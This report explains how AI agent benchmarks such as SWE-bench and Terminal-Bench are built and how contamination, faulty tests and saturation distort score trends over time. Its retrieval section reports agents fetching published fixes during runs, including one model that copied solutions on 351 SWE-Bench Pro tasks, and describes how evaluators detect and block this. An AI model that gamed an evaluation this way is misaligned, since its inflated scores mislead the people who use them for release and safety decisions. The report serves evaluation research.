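# Static benchmarks and automatically refreshed task pools for evaluating AI agents over time

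## What an agent benchmark consists of and what a score over time can mean

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Developers and outside researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, each with a grading program that checks whether the agent solved it. The usual score is the percentage of tasks solved.

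People often compare such scores over time and treat a rise from one model to the next as progress. The rise can be misleading whether or not the tasks changed in between. If the tasks stayed the same, their answers may have reached the newer model's training data, and if new tasks replaced old ones, the two scores come from different tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, results of this kind inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, so a misread trend can affect a judgement about whether a model is safe to release.

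### The parts of a task

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from software tasks in the format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user files an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request. A developer answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and often adds tests for the new behaviour. SWE-bench makes each task from one such issue and its pull request.

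OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue text describes a crash in the function kernS on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", with an error about a variable that has no value yet. The agent receives this text and a snapshot of the SymPy code from just before the fix. It has to find the cause and edit the files without seeing the tests.

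When the agent stops, the grading program, or verifier, runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, the new check is that kernS turns the string "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the matching mathematical expression. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' own change, and they catch an edit that fixes the bug but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

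The reference solution is the change that the project's developers merged. It shows that the task is solvable, because the fail-to-pass tests must pass once it is applied, but an agent doesn't have to imitate it. Some reference solutions are tiny. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes one from the web framework Django that stops usernames from ending in a stray line break by changing the end of a search pattern in two places. The average SWE-bench solution is larger, at about 33 lines across 1.7 files, and the agent has to find the right lines in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines.

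All this happens inside a container, an isolated software environment with the operating system, Python version and libraries that the old code needs. If the container is set up incorrectly, tests can fail no matter what the agent does.

To build the set, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Nobody wrote these tasks as exam questions, which explains their realism and some of their faults.

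Most of these parts also appear in benchmarks for tasks other than bug fixing. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a set of 89 command-line tasks such as configuring a web server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same parts for it: an instruction, an environment, a known-correct solution and a test. The paper also includes resources, meaning the processor, memory and time that the agent may use.

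### The harness and the budget

A model cannot open a file on its own. It needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that supplies the prompt, the tools and the limits, and returns the result of each action to the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs, shows how many choices this involves. The model gets a command line, two file-editing tools and a reminder of its remaining budget after each turn. It may use two million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), with a separate, larger allowance for re-reading stored text. The container has no network connection, and Epoch deletes the project's later history from it so that the agent cannot look up the human fix. Epoch's scores cover only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

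Such choices change scores a lot. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. The time limit can matter as much. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's baseline, Terminus-2. Under the standard time limits, Codex scored about 20 percentage points higher. Most of the gap disappeared with limits up to 32 times as long, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower.

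A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget together, and a change in any of them can be mistaken for progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits, and scores on the same benchmark rose significantly. Epoch re-ran key models and now leaves the older results off its default chart. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in one minimal harness to keep the comparison fair, but they warn that results from the harness's 1.x releases are not necessarily comparable with those from 2.x, which changed how a model issues commands.

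### Three designs

A fixed task set, such as SWE-bench, keeps the same tasks after release. Its main advantage is that anyone can run a 2026 model on exactly the problems that a 2023 model faced. But the answers are public, some of the tests turn out to be faulty, and the best systems eventually score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them (saturation).

A pipeline regularly adds new tasks to a refreshed task pool and usually retires old ones. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update, so the whole set turns over roughly every six months. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels each programming-contest problem with its contest date and scores a model only on problems newer than the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. Comparing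 two models with different cutoffs therefore requires problems newer than both cutoffs.

A versioned task set is a fixed set that its maintainers occasionally repair and reissue under a new version number. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, is Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 28 of its 89 tasks revised. Buchanan and colleagues argue that every release should have a version number and a public record of what changed. Both help readers compare results, because repairs can also change scores. In their runs of 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench versions, individual scores shifted by up to 12 points.

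*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 papers, recommends fixed sets for comparing methods under a stable protocol. It recommends refreshed pools for evaluating the newest models, where the main worry is contamination, a model's exposure during training to the test's tasks or answers. This advice is sensible for a single comparison at one time but less helpful for measuring a trend, which requires both stable tasks and unseen tasks.

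### A short history

The idea of a moving benchmark predates current agents. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) observed that language benchmarks were saturating quickly. GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, saturated within a year. On their platform, people wrote examples meant to fool a current model, other people checked them, and each new round started against stronger models. They thought the main hurdle to adoption was probably the objection that results on a changing benchmark cannot be compared. They replied that machine translation researchers already accepted that scores on the 2014 and 2016 test data are not comparable. They also advised keeping old rounds, and hoped that developers would upload their models so that the platform could score old models on new data.

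SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, when the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues described it as "continually updatable" because their collection procedure would work on any Python project on GitHub. But *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the benchmark had not been updated since its release.

Refreshing was adopted sooner where new questions are easy to obtain. LiveCodeBench (March 2024) drew on regular programming contests, and LiveBench (June 2024) on recent mathematics competitions, news articles and paper abstracts. Both consist mostly of self-contained questions, with no large codebase for an agent to work in. The next step for SWE-bench itself was to filter its existing tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, another fixed set,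 made up of 500 tasks that had passed the screening.

The first refreshed pools for software agents came in 2025. Until then, the main obstacle had been building the containers, because someone had to work out which libraries each old code snapshot needed. Zhang and colleagues used an agent to do this for SWE-bench-Live, which launched with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects and a plan for monthly updates. All the tasks were based on issues filed since January 2024. Jiang and colleagues also count SWE-MERA and LiveSWEBench among the continuously updated benchmarks for software agents.

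### What a difference between two scores contains

When a benchmark saturates, researchers commonly replace it with a harder one. Murphy (2026) notes in *Agent Island* that this makes progress over time difficult to evaluate. Refreshing a task pool causes a milder form of the same problem at every update.

Let S(m, t) be the pass rate of model m on task pool t, with the harness and the budget held constant. An old model has a score on the old pool, a new model has a score on the new pool, and the chart shows the difference between them. Subtract and add the old model's score on the new pool, and the difference splits in two:

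S(new model, new pool) − S(old model, old pool)
 = [S(new model, new pool) − S(old model, new pool)]
 + [S(old model, new pool) − S(old model, old pool)]

The first bracket (the progress bracket) compares two models on the same tasks. The second (the pool bracket) compares one model's scores on different tasks, so it contains only the effect of changing the pool.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model scored 40% on the old pool and the new model scores 45% on the new one. The chart shows a gain of 5 points. Someone then runs the old model on the new pool, and it scores 30%. The progress bracket is therefore 15 points (45 − 30), and the pool bracket is minus 10 (30 − 40). Without that extra run, this case would look the same as one in which the two pools were equally difficult and the new model was only 5 points better.

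On a fixed set the two pools are the same, so the pool bracket is zero as long as nothing the tasks depend on has changed since release. On a refreshed pool it can take any value, and measuring it requires rerunning old models. White and colleagues keep the LiveBench leaderboard to 40–50 models so that they can run them on about 200 questions each month. After the first two updates, the scores of models present in every version had dropped by about 1.2% on average, while the rank correlation from each version to the next stayed above 0.997. The pool bracket was thus small and nearly the same for every model, but the two updates had added or replaced only 222 questions in a benchmark of 1,000.

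The pool bracket can be far larger. GPT-4o solved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Both scores come from the same model, so the progress bracket is zero and the whole 17-point difference comes from the change of tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the new set was skewed towards easier tasks, but also found that scores rose within each difficulty band, which fits its explanation that screening had removed tasks no agent could fairly pass. A pool bracket can therefore combine a real difference in task difficulty with a difference in test quality.

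The split could also measure progress on the old pool, by running the new model there. The result would differ whenever the gap between the models is not the same on both pools. Measuring on the new pool is usually safer, because the old pool's answers have had more time to enter the new model's training data.

Leaked answers and faulty tests can distort either bracket. On a fixed set, a newer model that has seen more of the answers gains points in the progress bracket without being any more capable. On a refreshed pool, leakage can affect the pool bracket. In the invented example, that bracket is minus 10 because the old model fell from 40% to 30%. The fall might equally mean that the new tasks are harder, that the old model had seen some of the old answers, or that more of the new tests fail correct solutions. Faulty tests also shrink real differences. If one task in ten is impossible to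 pass, a gap of 20 points on the sound tasks becomes 18 points on the full set.

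## How the answers to fixed tasks reach the models

An agent can get the answer to a benchmark task through contamination during training or through retrieval during a run, when it finds a published copy while working on the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, treat these as separate problems in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025). Contamination is possible only if the answer existed when the developer collected the training data. Retrieval requires only that the agent can access the answer during the test, so it can inflate the score of a model that is older than the task.

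### Contamination in training

A model can learn the fix for a SWE-bench task without being trained on the benchmark itself, because the merged code, the issue discussion and the release notes are all on the web, where model developers collect training data.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter named edit_only. The issue text does not explicitly ask for it, so an agent working from the issue alone would have to guess the name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an edit_only parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

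It is hard to call this cheating, because programmers are supposed to know what is in Django 4.1 and users would want a model that knows it too. The knowledge distorts the score only because the test is faulty. It requires a detail that the task leaves out, and a model that has read the release notes can supply it.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a wider probe of every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference solution and the tests, while the model being questioned saw only what GPT-5 revealed. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, adapting to what earlier turns had brought out. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information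 had appeared and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".

A questioner that has access to the answer may reveal it, so a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in each case graded strong. OpenAI's staff also read the strong examples they published.

All three models produced strong cases, and the clearest came from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 gave it only the task's identifier, django-11099, and asked for the task text and the fix. Gemini reproduced the small username fix described in the previous section, including the new search pattern and the line numbers of the change. It had no issue text or code, so it can't have worked out the fix during the exchange.

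The other two published examples are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and some lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were in Astropy's public code until the fix deleted them, so quoting them shows memory of the code more than of the fix. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about Django's login code and produced the condition that the developers had added. It labelled its answer approximate and put the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, although OpenAI describes the answer as the exact reference solution. In that position, the condition would reject valid users on sites where people log in with, say, an email address, and Django's existing tests would probably catch the error.

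The probe shows that each model had seen at least some of the tasks or their fixes, but not how many points of a score come from memory. A questioner who already had the answer coaxed the model over fifteen turns, which is very different from a normal run, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks fell into each grade. It also left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differ in capability, so the probe does not rank the companies.

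The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which roughly indicates how much of it GPT-5.2 solved from memory. The true share could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the 31 correctly, or higher, because memory may also have helped on solvable tasks. OpenAI went further and wrote that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training. That may be right, but the probe did not measure it.

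### How many points memory adds

Anthropic tried to measure the effect in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the company's report on its tests of the model. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each generated solution came from memory by comparing it with the reference solution. The auditing model checked for signs such as matching distinctive comments, and was instructed to ignore any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic also used a simpler rule-based check for copied comments.

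Anthropic then dropped every task where either check had flagged an attempt by any model, and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview had led Opus 4.6 by 9.5 to 24.4 points, depending on the variant, and this lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. On these figures, memorised solutions explain a minor part of the progress from one model to the next.

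The method can only detect memorisation that shows in the finished code. A model that has memorised which file to edit, or which parameter name the tests expect, can write original code for the rest and still pass the filter. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect. As it put the flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly level while the older models' rates fell, which Anthropic considers consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

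A similar comparison was more reassuring for *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work other than bug fixing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4's passing solutions to its refactoring tasks scored only 0.08 to 0.16 for similarity to the reference solutions, far below what copied solutions would score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for the less visible kind of memory by disguising the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently, changed the order of definitions, rewrote code near the bug and reworded the issue. They left the bug in place and kept only rewritten code that gave the same results on the original tests. For three models that ran on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's pass rate fell by 14.4 points, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs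 of leakage.

Most of the loss came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The agents also had to search longer. In one Django task, an agent reached the same fix as before but took 217 actions instead of 37.

These losses measure familiarity with a project, which is broader than memory of particular answers and is partly a real skill. A disguise might also make any codebase harder to read. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had lost about a quarter of its passes. A similar loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that some of the drop came from the disguise making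 the code harder to read.

Exposure to a benchmark's answers does not always raise a model's score. Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. It then rewrote 100 of the items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all did better on the rewritten items than on the originals. CharXiv is not an agent benchmark, but the result is a reason not to assume that every leaked answer inflates a score.

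### Retrieval during a run

An agent that can run commands and reach the internet can look for the published fix. Sometimes the answer is already in the container's files, left there by whoever built it. In 2025 this still seemed rare. CAISI used a language model to search logs from when it gave agents internet access to install software. Across five models and 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it found two solutions, both by OpenAI's o3, that relied on a newer, already fixed version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 submitted a published answer in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI cautions that its search may have missed some cases.

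The numbers reported in 2026 are far larger. They concern SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the source, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds. The other 114 amount to 15.6 percentage points, so counting every copied solution would have overstated the effect of copying on the score threefold.

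Agents don't give the same result every time, so some of the 114 may have gone worse on the second attempt by chance. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, allows a check on this because Dan and colleagues counted changes in both directions. They report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 results changed the other way. If chance alone were responsible, the two counts should be about equal, whatever the model's pass rate. The net loss is 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731. Some of that loss may not come from blocking online lookups, because Dan and colleagues also hid leftover test files from the agent.

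Models differ in how often they look up answers when the network is open. With network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. An open network can therefore change how models rank. If newer models look up more answers than older ones, it also distorts the trend over time, just as contamination does.

Refreshing the task pool does not stop agents from finding answers online. A pipeline can build a SWE-bench-style task only after developers have merged the fix and its tests, so for a public project the answer is online before the task exists. A model that finished training before the fix was published cannot have memorised it, but an agent with internet access can still find it on the day the task comes out. A refreshed pool therefore needs network limits as much as a fixed set does.

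### Ways to protect a fixed set

The easiest protection against contamination is a canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. OpenAI recommends adhering strictly to canary strings. They work only if every developer filters for them, and outsiders cannot confirm that one did. A bigger weakness for benchmarks like SWE-bench is that the original sources contain no canary. The Django fix is in Django's own repository, so it remains there after a developer filters out the benchmark's copy. Anthropic removes benchmark material from its training data and still saw signs of memorisation in all three SWE-bench variants it examined.

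Password-protected files likewise keep automated web crawlers away from only the benchmark's copy of an answer, which helps when no other copy is public. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) suggests that benchmark authors go further and send solutions only to people who ask. But CAISI also found that the model it used to search logs was better at spotting illegitimate solutions when it had the intended ones for comparison. Restricting access to solutions therefore makes it harder for other evaluators to run the same check.

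Limiting network access directly stops agents from retrieving answers, provided that the container itself holds no trace of the fix. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model, and point out that this has no effect on what the model memorised in training.

Cutting off internet access also blocks legitimate uses. The most common one in CAISI's logs was installing software packages, and on security tasks agents also read documentation. CAISI therefore permits package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) kept its agents offline even though some issue texts link to web pages or images, so an agent may miss part of the problem description. A few tasks don't work offline at all. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, typically because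 of problems such as tests that need a network connection. *SWE Atlas* had to allow internet access because its harness needed it to run certain agents.

When evaluators choose different rules for internet access, their scores are no longer comparable, and they may not notice. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It found no clear instruction in the benchmark's documentation and learned of the difference only by reading logs that other evaluators had posted. When a test requires internet access, evaluators can fall back on reading the logs afterwards. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the answers, has a model review every log, and marks confirmed lookups as wrong.

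### Private tasks

Keeping the tasks private can close both routes, depending on where the tasks come from. Secrecy protects tasks only partly if the code behind them is public, because the model may have trained on that code and the agent may be able to find it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 commercial tasks from start-ups' code. OpenAI's probe found some contamination in the public part, so Scale AI's description of its material as code that models haven't been trained on is too strong for that part. The contamination was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI recommended the benchmark on that basis in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after its audit found many faulty tasks.

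Tasks that experts write from scratch have no earlier public version. For OpenAI's GDPval, specialists in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive, since people do work that SWE-bench avoids by taking tasks from GitHub's history and grading results with automated tests.

Privacy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can read every task and test in SWE-bench Verified, as well as the logs of the runs on its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could see later fixes in a project's history, others searched those logs to find which results were affected. Outsiders can't do that with a private set. ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into small puzzle worlds without instructions, is a typical case. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page, the organiser, ARC Prize, publishes separate results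 for the 25 public worlds but only overall scores for the 110 private ones, so readers have to trust that the private ones work properly. As a compromise, CAISI proposes that evaluators publish logs for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest hidden.

Testing a model can expose even a well-guarded task, because most leading models run on their developers' servers and the tasks must be sent there. ARC Prize has a "semi-private" set for this purpose and requires the companies to agree to keep no data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes only a separate, fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

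In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all the model's users to let the company store their prompts for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. This kept the tasks private but left the model without a score. The conflict is worse for anyone tracking progress over a long period, because they have to send the same private tasks to every new model, and one company that keeps a copy is enough to expose them.

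## Faulty tests, score ceilings and the repair of fixed task sets

A fixed task set needs maintenance even if its answers never leak. Some tests reject correct work, others accept wrong work, and some tasks break when software they depend on changes. These faults matter more as agents improve. A few impossible tasks barely affect the score when agents solve a quarter of a benchmark, but they may be most of the unsolved tasks once agents solve four fifths. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were slowing progress.

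### How a task can be faulty

Many faulty tests are stricter than the instructions. The task pylint-4551, from the Python code checker Pylint, requires diagrams that show the type hints programmers write next to their variables. The developers' fix included a new function named get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The issue text doesn't mention this function, so a working solution without a function of that name fails with an import error and gets no credit.

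Other instructions leave out whole requirements. The task sympy-18199 comes from a change that fixed three issues in nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The agent receives only the issue about the missing solution x = 0, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

A task's instructions can also contradict its tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

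Weak tests instead let wrong solutions pass. Dan and colleagues describe a task to add a cache, which stores earlier results so a program can reuse them. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Weak tests are common in SWE-bench Verified too. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. About 20% of the previously accepted solutions from the top 30 leaderboard entries failed these tests.

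Sometimes the environment is faulty even though the instructions and tests are fine. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the container lacked a program that a test needed. The test runner skipped the test, and the verifier counted the skip as a failure.

Task drift is a fault that develops after release, when something the task depends on changes, such as a package, website or data file. Containers prevent this only for dependencies stored inside them. In SWE-Bench Pro, 32 tasks still download software while the tests run.

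Weak tests raise scores, and most other faults lower them. These effects can partly cancel out in the overall score, so a plausible score is no evidence that individual tasks were graded correctly.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty. The tests were too strict in 49 tasks and checked functionality missing from the description in 26, while the remaining 7 had other problems.

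If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was within 14 tasks of that, which would explain why progress had slowed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the 84% ceiling, scoring 93.9%, or about 469 tasks. Even if it solved all of the other 418 tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI had called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but an agent can pass some of them by guessing the name that the tests expect or by reproducing the published fix from memory. The ceiling therefore holds only for an agent that works from the issue text and never happens to make the same arbitrary choices as the developers.

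Any calculation based on the score is also unreliable when the true ceiling is unknown. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By this method, the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% increased the horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method, because without a known saturation point the results "could really be anything".

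OpenAI sampled only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the sample was poorly suited to finding weak tests, which make a task easier to pass. The 82 faulty tasks are therefore a minimum for the whole benchmark, and they make up 16.4% of it. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests. The models read each task's instructions and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict, the models flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The top 30 leaderboard entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest, so overly strict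 tests make a task much harder but seldom impossible.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Some of those solutions are still wrong, because a looser test passes more solutions whether or not the original was too strict. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. So they treat their estimate of the lost credit, 33 to 60 tasks per leaderboard entry, as an upper bound.

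OpenAI's other audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents with access to the code ran tests and inspected failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and together marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

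The company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 held the record (The Decoder, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*).

A score of 80.3% is surprising on a benchmark that is 30% broken. Let f be the share of broken tasks and s the agent's score. An agent that passes every sound task earns 1 − f from them, so the rest of its score must come from broken tasks:

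share of broken tasks passed ≥ (s − (1 − f)) / f

With s = 0.803 and f = 0.30, this gives a minimum of 0.103 / 0.30, or 34%. The agent passed 587 tasks. At most 512 of those were sound, so it passed at least 75 of the 219 broken tasks. The minimum is 28% with the agents' count of broken tasks and 42% with the engineers' count. The agent probably failed some sound tasks, in which case it passed more broken ones than these minimums.

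An agent can score above 70% even when 30% of the tasks are labeled broken, partly because OpenAI counts a task as broken if an incomplete fix can pass its tests. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, the record agent passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if those included all 69 with weak tests, about 36 others had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The agent may have passed these by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or finding it online. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

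### Faults that appear only once agents are strong

Three people reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but it still contained these faults. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that some faults are hard to see until agents are good enough to run into them. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent receives the code and data of a published study, gets the code running and answers questions about the results. Early agents often failed because they could not resolve conflicts between software versions, so they never got far enough for a faulty question or grading rule to affect the result.

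Once agents scored near the top, Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the logs and checked the flagged cases by hand. They examined correct answers as well as wrong ones. They found that 15 tasks contained errors and that an agent could get the answer to 20 tasks without reproducing the study. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 had at least one.

In one task, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, but it could infer this from the plotting software's colour order without running the study's code. Another task's answer varied between runs. The benchmark's builders had got the same result in three runs of the code, but after several agents failed with no visible mistake, two more runs gave different results. A third task's answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.12 or the original study's Python 3.6.

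Strict tests fit the argument less well, since anyone who compares the pylint issue with its tests can see that the issue doesn't mention the name get_annotation. The obstacle to finding such faults was the cost of manual checking, which *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) puts at about $100 and 1.05 person-hours per task. Strong models have made these faults cheaper to find, whereas shortcuts and unstable answers were often found only because a strong agent had attempted the task.

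Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the faulty tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones. The result, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks and is still saturated. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation by whether scores can still reliably separate the top models, so a benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Nadgir and colleagues use a test of this kind. They treat two agents with scores s₁ and s₂ as tied if the difference is at most 1.96 standard errors, where

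standard error = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n ]

The default rule sets n to the square root of the number of tasks, which is very cautious. With 39 tasks, n is about 6.2, and an agent at 82.1% counts as tied with one at 100%. If n were 39, only agents at 92.3% or above would tie with one at 100%. The top five agents are tied either way, so this benchmark is saturated at the top, but under the default rule many small benchmarks would count as saturated too early.

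A saturated task set can no longer show whether next year's best agent is more capable than this year's, but it can still be useful, for example for comparing what agents cost to run. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted auditing and attempts to cheat its tests before release. Within months, its public issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues built a workflow in which agents investigate such reports and human maintainers decide what to change.

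One agent gathers a task's files, logs of earlier runs and users' complaints. An auditor agent uses this evidence to choose one of four labels: no fault, a mismatch between instruction and tests, task drift, or an environment problem. It also proposes a repair. A third agent then rebuilds the task, runs the reference solution and looks for reasons to reject the auditor's label or repair. The agents cannot change the benchmark themselves.

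Running the reference solution was essential for finding drift. The cheaper auditor models often gave conflicting answers about which tasks had drifted, but every drift fault that Buchanan and colleagues identified also broke the reference solution. This check would miss drift that makes a task easier or harder without breaking the reference solution.

The maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Of the 28, 16 had tests that didn't match the instructions, 12 had drifted and 8 had environment problems; some had more than one of these faults. Twelve drifted tasks is a lot for a benchmark only months old, and Buchanan and colleagues expect more tasks to drift.

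Of the 28 tasks on the final list of revisions, the workflow flagged 20 and missed 8, a recall of 71.4%. It also flagged 15 tasks that the maintainers left alone, so its precision was 57.1%. These false alarms are tolerable if a person checks every flag, but an automatic system would have altered all 15 tasks. Both percentages may be too high, because the workflow helped to produce the list. A fairer trial used 34 tasks from a different collection, Harbor-Index, whose maintainers reviewed every task themselves. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

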